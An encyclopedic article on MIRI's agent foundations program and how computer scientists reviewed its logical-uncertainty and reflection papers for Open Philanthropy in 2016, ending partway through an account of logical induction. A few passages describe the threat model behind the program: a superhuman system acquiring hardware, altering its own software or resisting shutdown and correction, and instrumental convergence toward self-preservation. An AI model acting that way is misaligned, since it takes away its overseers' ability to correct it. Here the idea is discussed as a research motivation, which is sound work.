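# How machine-learning researchers received MIRI's agent foundations research

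## What MIRI was trying to do and how machine-learning research is judged

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the dangers of AI systems more capable than people. From 2013 its main work was agent foundations, mathematical research on how an ideal agent (any system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal) should reason and decide. MIRI's staff thought this theory was necessary for alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. Most AI researchers in those years worked on machine learning, in which programs improve at a task by training on data, and MIRI's research shared few of their methods or aims. Their opinion of it bears on whether the work was good and whether MIRI helped or hurt the standing of alignment research.

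Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded MIRI in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. MIRI's chief executive, Bourgon (2024), writes in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that the founders at first wanted to reach smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky abandoned that assumption, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment, then called "the Friendly AI problem". From about 2006 to 2012 it mostly built communities of people interested in existential risk and in better reasoning, and it ran a conference, the Singularity Summit.

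The institute turned to technical research in early 2013. It had sold its conference to Singularity University and agreed to give up its name, and MIRI (2013) announced the new name together with "a singular focus on research". The choice of name took researchers' views into account, since some had told the institute that they could feel awkward working for an organization whose name sounded narrow or "partisan". A month later, MIRI's *Welcome to Intelligence.org* (2013) described a shift away from "movement-building" and a home page that featured the institute's research and research advisers prominently. The operation stayed small, with three people on the research team in mid-2015 and expenses of $1.65 million that year, according to Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving.

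Agent foundations remained MIRI's main focus until 2017, when it moved most of its effort to more engineering-heavy research. Since 2023 it has put policy and public communication first. Its presence at machine-learning conferences now comes from policy work too. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) covers six papers by its governance team at a workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML).

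### The four problems

Soares and Fallenstein set out the program in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014). They looked for problems that mathematicians could make progress on immediately, that few others were working on, that would help with aligned systems in particular if solved, and that nobody could safely leave to an AI system to solve. Six topics met these criteria. Four, grouped under the heading "highly reliable agent designs", form the core of agent foundations. The other two concern systems that accept correction and systems that learn what to value.

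Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about facts that follow from what one already knows but would take too much computation to work out. An example is a box containing a Rube Goldberg machine that carries a ball to one of two exits. Ordinary probability can be used by someone who does not know which machine is inside. It works less well for someone who has the full blueprint but no time to trace every lever, because it treats anyone who knows the machine as already knowing where the ball will come out. Formally, if statement A implies statement B, then B must be at least as probable as A, and every provable statement must have probability 1, however long its proof. No real reasoner can meet these requirements. MIRI wanted rules for assigning sensible probabilities before the computation is finished, and this work led to its 2016 method, logical induction.

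A simple example of the problem in decision theory is a prisoner's dilemma played against a copy. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players can cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. When a deterministic program plays against an exact copy of itself, neither can influence the other, so a standard causal analysis holds the opponent's move fixed and recommends defection. But the two programs must make the same move, so they do better if they cooperate. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that the causal analysis picks the wrong action. A better theory would have to specify what would follow if a program gave an output that it does not in fact give, and they had no such theory. They also could not settle whether the same algorithm in another programming language counts as a copy, or whether an algorithm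 that makes the same choice only 98% of the time does. MIRI later responded with functional decision theory, under which an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure is run or predicted.

An AI system that designs a smarter successor cannot fully predict what the successor will do, because if it could, the successor would not be any smarter. It therefore has to judge the successor on general grounds, for instance that the successor reasons much as it does and that its own reasoning is sound. This argument fails in formal logic because, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. An AI that trusts only what it can prove therefore cannot justify trusting a successor that uses the same formal system. MIRI calls this topic Vingean reflection, after the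 novelist Vernor Vinge, who stressed how hard it is for people to predict agents smarter than themselves.

The last topic is world models that include the agent. In Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of induction, a predictor receives a string of bits from an environment, considers every computable environment that could have produced them, and gives more weight to the simpler ones. That predictor stands outside the environment. A real AI system runs on hardware inside the world it is trying to predict, so it should consider only worlds that contain it, and nobody knew how to state that restriction properly. Goals raise a further difficulty, which MIRI illustrated in a 2015 essay on its approach with a Jupiter-sized computer instructed to make as much diamond as possible. Suppose the computer's model of the world starts with atoms, so that diamond means carbon atoms each bonded to four others.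 If the computer learns that atoms consist of protons, neutrons and electrons, it needs some way to find the diamond in its new model. MIRI researchers later recast much of the agenda around embedded agency, the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about.

### Why MIRI put theory first

One of MIRI's favorite examples was a 2002 experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary search program to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal. The program found a design that used the circuit board's tracks as a radio and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. Tests on a simulated board with no radio effects would never have exposed this. Soares and Fallenstein infer that testing alone cannot justify confidence in a system that searches more widely than its designers can imagine. The designers also need to know exactly what problem the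 system is supposed to solve and why it should be expected to solve it. Without a principled account of reasoning, they will get some of this wrong. Programmers today can usually correct such mistakes by shutting a program down and editing it, but a system smarter than its operators might acquire other hardware, alter its own software or resist the change.

MIRI took computer chess as its model for the kind of theory it had in mind. Edgar Allan Poe argued in 1836 that no mere machine could play the game. In 1950 Claude Shannon described a program that would play perfectly if it had the computing power to search every line of play. Deep Blue, the practical program that beat the world champion, came forty-six years later. It never searched the full tree of moves, but its designers needed the concept of such a tree. MIRI accordingly split the open problems of AI into those that researchers could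 solve with unlimited computing power and those that they could not solve even then. It placed most AI research, including deep learning, in the first group and worked on the second group itself.

The chess example gives MIRI less support than it needed, because it shows that a solution in principle can come first and prove useful, not that engineers must have one before they can build something that works. Soares and Fallenstein conceded that practice has often preceded theory and that poorly understood heuristics might well be enough to produce superintelligence, but they doubted that anyone could align the result. They also granted that their research might be irrelevant, but thought that was a smaller risk than making no preparations.

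Much of MIRI's mathematics uses formal logic because mathematicians already had tools for stating and manipulating claims such as "this program outputs 7" in it, not because MIRI expected advanced AI to work by proving theorems. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*, Soares (2016) wrote that practical advanced systems "will almost certainly not be logic-based". He agreed that a system reasoning with probabilities would probably escape the difficulty that Gödel's theorem creates, since people more or less manage to trust themselves, but he wanted a theory of how. To the objection that real systems will run on heuristics, he replied that a heuristic that approximates something unworkable will probably not work well either. This seems right for heuristics designed as approximations, but it is less convincing for neural networks, which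 engineers mostly train without any stated ideal of reasoning to approximate.

### How machine-learning work earns credit

Machine-learning researchers make their reputations mainly at conferences, the best known of which include NeurIPS, ICML and AISTATS, where reviewers from the field accept or reject full papers. For 2026, AISTATS asked reviewers to grade each paper on soundness, significance and novelty, with further sections for clarity and relation to prior work. Reviewers must decide for themselves what is significant, and they follow the habits of the field. A typical paper proposes a method, tests it on data that other groups also use, and reports that it is more accurate or needs less computation than earlier methods. Theoretical papers need few experiments, but researchers writing them usually try to prove that an algorithm is efficient and performs well within a stated amount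 of time.

The last of these separates MIRI's mathematics from its nearest neighbors in the field. Suppose a program makes a forecast each round by combining the advice of N experts, and then learns the outcome. Its regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single expert. For suitable losses between 0 and 1, a standard algorithm keeps regret after T rounds below √(T ln N / 2). With ten experts and 1,000 rounds, the bound is about 0.034 per round, a figure an engineer can use. An asymptotic guarantee is a proof of what a method does in the limit of unlimited time, so a method that has one can still perform terribly for longer than anyone will ever run it.

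MIRI's main results on logical uncertainty were deliberately asymptotic. Soares stated that MIRI was not looking for practical algorithms. He started from Solomonoff's induction, which no computer can carry out. Compared with that, an algorithm whose running time grows doubly exponentially is progress, because a computer could in principle finish running it. Experiments had little place in this research because the systems it concerned did not exist. MIRI's collaborators wrote some code, including a Haskell implementation of players that cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma after proving facts about each other's source code, but it illustrated theorems and set no benchmark records.

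MIRI also published its work differently. It released the 2014 agenda as its own technical report and sent other papers to workshops or to a small conference on artificial general intelligence. There were exceptions, such as a 2016 paper by Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein on a problem in game theory, which appeared at Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, an established conference.

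The widest gap between MIRI's work and machine-learning standards was probably in how it related to the existing literature. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* excuses authors from discussing work that became public less than two months before the deadline, which suggests they are expected to keep up with anything older. MIRI chose its problems partly because few people were working on them. Soares described its most interesting results as "low-hanging fruit on strange branches" and thought such problems were often an awkward fit for academia. When few people work on a problem, few can judge whether a solution to it matters, however good the mathematics is. Open Philanthropy had this difficulty when it looked for people qualified to assess MIRI.

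Some lukewarm judgments of MIRI's papers may therefore reflect a difference in aims, but that does not excuse every fault. Whatever a paper's aims, its proofs should be correct and its purpose clear, and Soares himself admitted that the notation in one MIRI paper was more unusual than it needed to be. The conferences also leave some room for ambitious ideas. NeurIPS (2026) has a category for theory and another for highly novel ideas too large to validate in one paper, though it sets a high bar for the second.

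### Evidence about what researchers thought

A researcher may find a MIRI proof correct but unimportant, dislike the way MIRI's staff write, and still share their fear of catastrophe. Evidence that a researcher holds one of these opinions is weak evidence that they hold the others, and the available sources cover different opinions.

Commissioned reviews examine the mathematics most closely. In 2016 Open Philanthropy obtained eight from outside academics, who had read the papers and could write anonymously. Such reviews can show whether a competent outsider finds a particular result sound, new or difficult. But eight reviewers don't represent a whole field, and judging a theorem doesn't settle whether the whole program is worth pursuing.

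Funders have written about that larger question. One Open Philanthropy staff member spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda, far more than a conference reviewer would. But funders are comparing MIRI with other uses of their money, and their reports of mainstream researchers' attitudes are second-hand.

Papers that build on MIRI's work show what researchers did with it, which is harder to fake than an opinion. If people outside MIRI use its definitions or extend its theorems, they found them useful. A citation alone is weaker evidence, because researchers also cite work out of courtesy or to attack it. A lack of follow-up work is even harder to interpret, since a researcher who never built on MIRI's work may have judged it worthless, never heard of it, or seen nowhere to publish a sequel.

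Surveys and interviews can reach people who have no tie to MIRI. *Draft quantitative analysis of interviews with 97 AI researchers* drew 92 of its subjects from NeurIPS or ICML submissions, which is about as close to the ordinary field as a sample can get. Low response rates are a weakness. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people and heard from 111, and most of the safety researchers among them came through a single fellowship. The questions matter as much as the sample. Field found that 63% of respondents had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals will tend to seek the same means, such as self-preservation. This measures how familiar respondents were with a concept MIRI promoted, not what they thought of MIRI.

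Testimony can explain why one person took up or avoided a topic, which citation counts cannot. It cannot establish how common that motive was, and witnesses have interests that may bias their accounts. In the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, a MIRI employee, speaking personally, called the agent foundations team "a slam dunk at the time" and credited it with ideas that had become foundational to discussions of agency in AI more broadly. The "slam dunk" remark is good evidence of how the work looked from inside MIRI, but the claim about its influence on other researchers should be checked against their papers.

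## The 2016 review of MIRI's papers by computer scientists

In 2016 Open Philanthropy was considering a large grant to MIRI, and its staff found MIRI's work especially hard to evaluate. They asked MIRI for its most noteworthy results from the previous 18 months and sent those that had been written up to computer scientists. MIRI's staff spent much time on the process and answered the criticisms in public, so readers can follow the disagreement down to individual steps in the proofs.

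### How the review worked

The final list had five items: three finished papers, an unfinished draft by Vadim Kosoy, and logical induction, which nobody had yet written up. Four dealt with logical uncertainty, and the other with reflective reasoning, in which a system reasons about computations like its own.

Open Philanthropy commissioned eight anonymous outside reviewers, seven of them computer science professors and one a graduate student. It also used four technical advisers: Paul Christiano (University of California, Berkeley), Jacob Steinhardt (Stanford), Christopher Olah (Google Brain) and Dario Amodei (OpenAI). Two advisers and two outside reviewers read each of the four written papers, except that a paper on theorem proving had only one outside reviewer because Open Philanthropy had trouble finding people with the right background. The papers therefore received seven outside reviews,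 although there were eight outside reviewers.

The outsiders and the advisers answered different questions, as Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation, explained in an email that Soares later published. The outsiders were to assess whether the arguments were reasonable, how new and difficult the results were, and whether they improved understanding of reasoning with limited time. They were not asked what they thought of MIRI's warnings. The advisers were to assess whether more results like these would reduce the risks from AI.

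Daniel Dewey, Open Philanthropy's program officer for AI risk, spent about 100 hours on the agenda and also had many conversations with MIRI's staff. Finally, the advisers met for a day with Dewey, Beckstead and the executive director, Holden Karnofsky. Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains nine reviews of the three finished papers, five by outsiders and four by advisers. The reviews of Kosoy's draft and of logical induction are not public.

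### A theorem prover that reasons about itself

Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, studied how a system can trust its successor. Their example is an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but may replace itself with an updated version. The designers could require every update to come with a proof that it is safe. But if an update may also change the rules for accepting later updates, the system needs a guarantee that whatever it can prove safe really is safe. By Gödel's theorem, it cannot prove this about its own logic.

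Fallenstein and Kumar needed an extra assumption to get that confidence. They worked in higher-order logic (HOL), the language of a family of programs that check mathematical proofs, and built a copy of HOL inside HOL. To show that anything provable in the copy is also true outside it, they assumed that there is an infinite set so large that the usual ways of building bigger sets from smaller ones never reach it. A logic that assumes n + 1 such sets, each inside the next, can be used to show that anything provable in a logic that assumes only n is true. Each update therefore uses up one set. The number of updates remaining also falls by one each time, so a single argument covers any finite number of updates.

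Fallenstein and Kumar turned this into working software. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that people who study only the theory may misjudge where the engineering difficulties lie, and the two researchers did run into problems that earlier theoretical work had not made obvious.

The paper's one outside reviewer admired it and found it exceptionally well written. As far as they knew, nobody had previously built an arbitrarily deep tower of such reasoning in a general-purpose logic. They estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately, and that universities could train only a few more each year. The number is small mostly because few people are good at both mathematical logic and software. The reviewer thought that someone with both skills could finish the implementation in well under a year, though the design decisions behind it were harder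 to predict.

The reviewers' main reservation was that Fallenstein and Kumar had not applied the method to any actual self-updating program. The two researchers also seemed not to have built a proof checker inside HOL, which such a program would need. Soares agreed, and reported that Kumar's follow-up project was going slowly because HOL needed more development first.

Kumar worked at the University of Cambridge and had co-written much of the earlier work on formalizing HOL that the paper extends. The paper had passed peer review at Interactive Theorem Proving, a conference in the field, and it barely mentions AI. It was the MIRI paper that an outsider praised most and the one closest to an established research community. That closeness probably helped the reviewer see what was new in it.

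The advisers were less interested because they doubted that the problem would ever come up. One thought this was the most impressive MIRI work they knew of but rated it less promising than usual as safety research. They expected AI systems to rely on heuristics and use logic only where it helped. They thought a theorem-proving AI, if one came, would probably take much longer to arrive, and that its designers would have easier ways around the difficulty, such as adding enough extra axioms to cover any fixed number of successors. Soares replied that MIRI was studying the failure for what it might show about a deeper gap in theories of reasoning, and that covering a fixed number of successors would hide the gap without explaining it.

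The other adviser was also skeptical, but thought the work was about as promising as other safety research they had seen proposed. They added that anyone who thought the answer was obvious had probably not engaged seriously with MIRI's argument.

### *Inductive Coherence*

Probabilities are called coherent if they respect every logical relation between statements. No real reasoner can achieve coherence, but a program can approach it by revising its estimates in stages. Approaching coherence is a weak requirement on its own, because the program could give a theorem any probability until it found a proof, and then raise it to 1.

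*Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) is about assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before a proof is found. Suppose a fast program lists statements in groups of three, and exactly one statement in each group is provably true. At stage n, an inductively coherent method must give the three statements in the nth group probabilities whose sum approaches 1 as n grows, even if the proofs become far too long to find in time. As a result, if a fast program lists only theorems, the method eventually gives each new theorem on the list a probability near 1, even if it could not have proved that theorem by then.

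The paper includes an algorithm that does this by brute force. It runs randomly chosen programs, treats their output as claims about which statements are true, and throws out any batch of claims that it finds inconsistent with what it has already accepted. A statement's probability is the chance that it ends up accepted. Someone who cannot compute the 10^100th decimal digit of pi should give a probability of about 10% that it is a 7. Garrabrant and colleagues had no reason to expect their method to arrive at that figure, and said it probably could not.

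One outside reviewer was working on how to make decisions with limited computation and liked the general subject. The theorems seemed correct to them and the writing clear, but they did not find the results particularly interesting. They saw no reason why these properties were the right ones to ask for, and they did not see how a user could build in prior beliefs. They also noted that the algorithm's running time is doubly exponential, meaning that the exponent itself grows exponentially. They had glanced at two or three other MIRI papers and described the researchers as "smart guys" with "no real computer science sensibilities", though they asked readers to take their lack of excitement with a huge grain of salt.

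The same reviewer's most serious objection concerned finite time. Someone who has to decide soon must use an early estimate, and the reviewer suspected, correctly, that no program could tell how far that estimate was from its final value. Suppose a program could tell whether an estimate was within 1/4 of its final value. Then one could go through the stages until the estimate was that close and check whether it was above 1/2. It would be above 1/2 for every theorem and below 1/2 for every statement that arithmetic refutes, but logicians proved long ago that no program can separate the two. The argument works against any computable method whose probabilities become coherent in the limit, which is the kind of method MIRI was looking for, so a better algorithm would not have answered the objection. Soares did not discuss the point in his published comments.

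Soares did answer the paper's other outside reviewer, who was "not extremely impressed" and wanted natural examples in which the new method gives sensible probabilities and older ones do not. He agreed that the lack of examples was a weakness and supplied one. The standard axioms of arithmetic include infinitely many axioms of induction. Some earlier methods, including a simple adaptation of Solomonoff's, treat these as independent, so the probability that all of them are true is zero. A reasoner using such a method cannot assume the axioms of arithmetic and reason from them, but the new method allows this. This is a technical improvement, but it would mostly interest people who already wanted to assign probabilities to arithmetical statements.

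The adviser whose review is public thought the paper was better written than most conference submissions but doubted it had much to do with safety. A system could satisfy the definition and still be certain of something false today, as long as it would correct the mistake given more computation. The adviser preferred work such as double Q-learning. Q-learning, a popular way of training systems by reward, tends to overestimate how good its options are, and double Q-learning fixes this in systems that people use. Soares agreed such research was worthwhile but expected the machine-learning community to do it without MIRI's help.

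### The dispute over delayed feedback

MIRI's other paper on logical uncertainty, *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor, 2016), dealt with the statistical patterns that *Inductive Coherence* could miss, such as the frequency of sevens among the digits of pi. It treated the prediction of long computations as a forecasting problem, in which a learner makes a series of predictions using a pool of forecasters. Because longer computations take longer to finish, the learner waits longer and longer to find out whether it was right.

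They used a simple example to show why this is difficult. Someone flips a fair coin and uses the result once, then flips a second coin and uses the result ten times, a third a hundred times, and so on. The learner has to predict every use of a coin before seeing how that coin landed. The best prediction is always a 50% chance of heads. Under squared error, a cautious forecaster who always predicts 50% loses 1/4 on each prediction. A gambler who is always certain of heads loses 0 when the coin lands heads and 1 when it lands tails, or 1/2 on average.

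After four coins and 1,111 predictions, the cautious forecaster has lost about 278 points. If the fourth coin landed heads, the gambler has lost at most 111, even if the first three all landed tails. If it landed tails, the gambler has lost at least 1,000. The latest coin accounts for about nine-tenths of all predictions, so the gambler's total loss depends mostly on how that coin landed. A second gambler who always bets on tails does well when the first does badly, so after every coin one of the two has lost far less than the cautious forecaster.

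One outside reviewer, who clearly knew the research on delayed feedback, asked why the paper had not simply used the exponentially weighted average. This standard algorithm averages the forecasters' predictions, giving each forecaster a weight of e^(−ηL), where L is the forecaster's total loss so far and η is a learning rate that the user picks. The reviewer thought it should handle delays as well as any other method, and wanted the paper to explain why if it didn't.

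Soares replied that the coin example was meant to show this failure, and the arithmetic supports him. If the learning rate is 0.1 and the fourth coin lands heads, the gambler on heads ends up at least 166 points ahead of the cautious forecaster, with at least 16 million times the weight. The average will then be almost certain of heads for all 10,000 uses of the fifth coin, even though that coin is also fair. Its expected loss is about 1/2 per prediction, twice what it should be. A smaller learning rate only delays the failure, because the lead grows roughly tenfold with each coin. Discounting later predictions so that each coin matters about equally solves this example, but it fails if the kth coin lasts for 10^(10^k) predictions.

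Soares was right about the algorithm, but the reviewer had some excuse for missing it. Garrabrant and colleagues wrote that any method that weights forecasters by their regret would have trouble here, but they never named the exponentially weighted average, which a specialist would probably look for first. Soares conceded that the authors were not "natives to this subfield".

Garrabrant and colleagues also used the coins to argue that no learner could keep its average regret near zero, so regret was a poor measure of success. The paper's other outside reviewer questioned this, because they thought the cautious forecaster's regret does vanish in expectation. Each claim is true for a different measure of regret. If the cautious forecaster is compared with whichever gambler turns out to be luckiest after the coins fall, its regret is always at least 15% of the number of predictions. If it is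 compared on expected loss with a gambler chosen beforehand, it has no regret, because each gambler's expected loss is twice as large. So the example doesn't show that every ordinary measure of regret fails, but it does show that the exponentially weighted average does badly by either measure.

MIRI's own algorithm, EvOp, compares two forecasters only on a sparse set of predictions, each made after the previous one's result is known. With the coins, this leaves roughly one comparison per coin, so a lucky streak of a thousand identical results counts once. If the pool contains a forecaster whose predictions are the best possible given the information available, EvOp's predictions converge to that forecaster's, but slowly. After 20 coins, the cautious forecaster would have lost 5 points in these comparisons and a gambler about 10 on average, which is not yet an overwhelming difference, and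 EvOp would already have made more than 10^19 predictions. Garrabrant and colleagues wrote that to call their bounds weak was "an understatement".

The reviewer who had asked about weighted averages also found gaps in the main proof. The proof used an inequality that holds for a fixed number of comparisons, but the number of comparisons was itself random. It also relied on an unproven assumption that certain quantities formed a Markov chain, in which each step depends on the past only through the step before. The reviewer could not confirm the result but suspected that the proof was repairable with considerable effort. Soares admitted that the argument was "a bit lax", and Jessica Taylor, a co-author, posted clarifications. The current version of the paper handles each possible number of comparisons separately and adds up the probabilities, much as the reviewer had suggested. The objections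 therefore exposed careless writing but did not refute the theorem.

The two outside reviewers gave very different estimates of how hard the work was. The first, who had checked the proof, thought that a postdoc or junior professor with the right background could reproduce the results in a couple of weeks and would need a month or two to write a correct argument. The second thought that a competent graduate student could do it in "a day or two", because the paper only showed that its algorithm finishes in finite time. That description leaves out the paper's main result, the convergence theorem, and the lower estimate is hard to reconcile with the gaps the first reviewer found. The second reviewer also knew of no other work on unbounded delays, while the first listed nine papers and theses on delayed feedback and said that two of their results already allowed for unbounded delays. One of these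 results requires the delays to grow more slowly than the number of predictions, a condition the coins don't meet. The longer estimate deserves more weight, but even that is modest for a paper MIRI had put forward as noteworthy.

Neither reviewer thought the paper did much to solve the problem that motivated it. One called it "self-defeating" to allow infinitely many forecasters and unlimited computation when the problem arises from a shortage of computation. An adviser similarly objected to the assumption that the pool already contains an ideal forecaster. That assumption in effect takes for granted the hard part, that whatever predicts short computations well will also predict long ones well. Soares defended the strong assumptions as necessary in such a difficult setting. He thought the result was less trivial than the reviewers had recognized, but agreed that it was small and easy to come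 up with.

Soares's main defense was that the two papers belonged together. MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* (2016) had called them "perhaps our most significant results from the past year", but Soares now wrote that neither was very compelling on its own. MIRI had been surprised that the simplest methods for respecting logical relations and for learning statistical patterns did not fit together, and attempts to combine them led to logical induction. But Open Philanthropy had asked its outside reviewers about each paper separately, so the reviewers had little chance to judge this argument.

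### What Soares predicted

Before reviewers received the papers, Beckstead asked Soares to forecast the reviews. Soares gave probabilities that an outside reviewer would call each paper good, bad or "meh", and warned that he had not thought very hard about these estimates.

| Paper | Good | Meh | Bad | What the public outside reviews said |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% | 60% | 20% | Two reviewers, both unimpressed; neither found an error |
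| The delays paper | 8% | 57% | 35% | Two reviewers, both negative; one found gaps in the proof |
| Fallenstein and Kumar | 10% | 65% | 25% | One reviewer, very favorable |

His predictions were most accurate for *Inductive Coherence*. He expected most reviewers to find it fairly well written and correct, and to be unsure whether the mathematics was hard or what it was for, which is close to what they wrote. He also predicted that someone would say the delays paper ignored standard simplifications from online learning, and he was right that reviewers were less likely to be pleased with it than with the other finished papers. For Kosoy's draft, he put 25% on good reviews and 40% on bad ones, and Open Philanthropy reported "very mixed" reviews.

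Soares's prediction was furthest off for Fallenstein and Kumar's paper. He gave it half the chance of a good review that he gave *Inductive Coherence*. He thought most readers would not understand it and a few would dismiss it as an attempt to do what Gödel had proved impossible, but it got the best review of the three. He had also written that he would be "quite surprised" if the reviewers found serious technical flaws, and one of them then declined to vouch for the main theorem of a paper Soares had co-written. Five reviews are too few to show how well calibrated he was, but they suggest that he could predict outsiders' views of MIRI's motives better than their views of its technical work.

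MIRI had also told Open Philanthropy that reviewers would probably be unimpressed without long discussions, whether or not it had made real progress. If that is right, lukewarm reviews are weak evidence against the research. But MIRI's correct prediction isn't evidence for the research either, since anyone who thought the papers were unimportant would have predicted the same reviews.

Before the reviews, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote comments that gave a reason to expect this. He thought that ideas useful for safe AI would turn out to be simple, and that reviewers who had not struggled with the problem for years would think they could have come up with those ideas themselves. He regarded difficult proofs as a sign that MIRI was still confused about a subject. He had a point, since a simple definition can matter more than a hard theorem. But besides calling *Inductive Coherence* easy, its reviewers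 asked why its definition was the right one, and nobody could answer that by pointing to the years MIRI had spent on the problem.

### The verdict and the grant

Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress on agent foundations and that the agenda had limited potential to reduce the risks from AI compared with other research it might support. It was less sure of the second conclusion, and some advisers thought that versions of the research could be quite valuable if done well. But the advisers agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy judged that the reviewed results together were about what one might expect from an intelligent graduate student working without supervision for one to three years, and that a supervised student would have done substantially more. This estimate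 covers only the results on the list, not everything MIRI's staff had worked on in those 18 months.

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 anyway and said there was a strong chance it would renew the grant the next year. It had considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers, but decided against it mainly because of its doubts about the research. Several of its reasons for the grant had little to do with the papers. MIRI had described the alignment problem in depth as early as 2001, when it got little attention elsewhere. It had also helped other researchers and organizations get started, and its staff had spent a lot of time on the review. Open Philanthropy also wanted more people with different approaches working on AI risk, and hoped that MIRI's new machine-learning research might turn out better. But it worried that MIRI's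 manner had put some AI researchers off the subject.

Open Philanthropy's remaining reason for the grant was doubt about its own judgment. Christiano, who had thought about these questions longer than its other advisers, was also the most optimistic about MIRI's work. Open Philanthropy meant the size of the grant as a signal and chose an amount close to what it expected to give stronger academic researchers in the area. But it said when explaining the grant that MIRI's research alone was not worth as much as theirs.

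MIRI (2016) called the reviews "generally negative" and most of the criticisms reasonable. According to Soares, he and the advisers disagreed mainly because he was more pessimistic than they were about aligning advanced AI without a principled understanding of how it reasons, and more hopeful that basic research could change which kind of AI came first. *MIRI update and fundraising case* also gives this pessimism as one source of the dispute. These disagreements are about the future of AI, so reading the three papers could not have resolved them.

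The advisers may also have undervalued MIRI's approach because they had recently chosen another. All four had co-written "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a research agenda much closer to ordinary machine learning, and their reviews consistently favored research tied to current systems. But such bias cannot explain the whole result. Christiano had previously collaborated with MIRI, and the outside reviewers, who did not have to compare safety agendas, were at least as hard on the two logical uncertainty papers as the advisers were.

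The choice of papers is a more serious limitation. Open Philanthropy asked for work by newer staff because it wanted to know whether further hires would be useful and because some older work might have involved Christiano. That made sense for deciding whether to help MIRI grow, but it makes the reviews a poor guide to MIRI's work as a whole. Soares had also counted the two logical uncertainty papers as a single result and suggested the game theory paper by Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein for the fifth place. Open Philanthropy's final list did not include it, although Soares gave it at least a 40% chance of a good review, higher than he gave any paper the reviewers read.

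No outsider reviewed logical induction, the result MIRI thought more impressive than its older work. When Open Philanthropy was commissioning the reviews, there was no paper to send, and MIRI had asked it to keep the result confidential. Only Dewey and Christiano saw the result presented and wrote assessments. Open Philanthropy said it would remain substantially uncertain about the result until it could study a written version. MIRI released one, *Logical Induction* (2016), in September, the same month the grant was announced.

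## Logical induction and the reviewer who changed a funder's mind

MIRI researcher Scott Garrabrant arrived at logical induction while trying to combine the aims of MIRI's two earlier papers on logical uncertainty, which were to respect logical relations and to learn statistical patterns. *Logical Induction*, which he wrote with Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Andrew Critch, Soares and Taylor, achieves both with one condition about betting.

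The condition is a weaker form of an old rule that a person's probabilities should never lead them to accept a Dutch book, which is a set of bets that loses money however things turn out. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti used this rule to defend the ordinary laws of probability, since anyone whose probabilities break those laws will accept a Dutch book. The rule is too strict for mathematics. A bookmaker who has computed a digit of pi can offer a losing bet on it to a customer who hasn't, and the customer may think it fair. Only someone who already knew every mathematical fact would be safe. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, credit the philosophers Ian Hacking and Ellery Eells with calling for a weaker standard. MIRI's version requires only that no quick betting method can win without limit while risking a limited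 sum.

### Prices, traders and the criterion

The method treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices. Each day the reasoner posts a price between $0 and $1 for every statement in a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 40 cents corresponds to a probability of 40%. The reasoner must buy or sell shares at the posted price. Meanwhile a theorem prover adds to a list of proved statements. On day n the list might contain every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. The aim is to post good prices before the proofs arrive.

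A trader is a program that issues buy and sell orders each day in response to the prices so far. The number of steps it takes to work out its strategy for day n must grow no faster than some polynomial in n, such as n² or n³. The size of its orders must also change continuously with the prices, so it cannot buy a hundred shares at any price below 50 cents and switch to selling a hundred at 50 cents. One simple trader buys whichever is cheaper, a statement or its double negation, and sells the other. It profits from any gap between the two prices, whatever the statement means.

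MIRI's researchers judged a trader by valuing its cash and shares in every possible "world". A world is any assignment of true and false to the statements that treats words such as "and" and "not" correctly and agrees with everything on the list so far. A trader exploits the market if, across all days and all the worlds still possible on each day, there is a limit to its total loss but none to its total gain. Prices satisfy the logical induction criterion if no trader that keeps to the time limit exploits them, and a method that produces such prices is called a logical inductor.

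Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever and a trader buys one share a day. If a proof appears on day 10, the trader has never had more than $5 at risk, and every share it holds is then worth 50 cents more than it cost. After 1,000 days the trader is $500 ahead, and its gains have no limit, so these prices fail the criterion. The lower bound rules out gamblers who double their stake after every loss, because they may have to go into unlimited debt before they win.

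### How the algorithm sets each day's prices

It is not obvious that any computable prices could meet this criterion, because there are infinitely many traders and each one's trades depend on the prices the algorithm has to choose.

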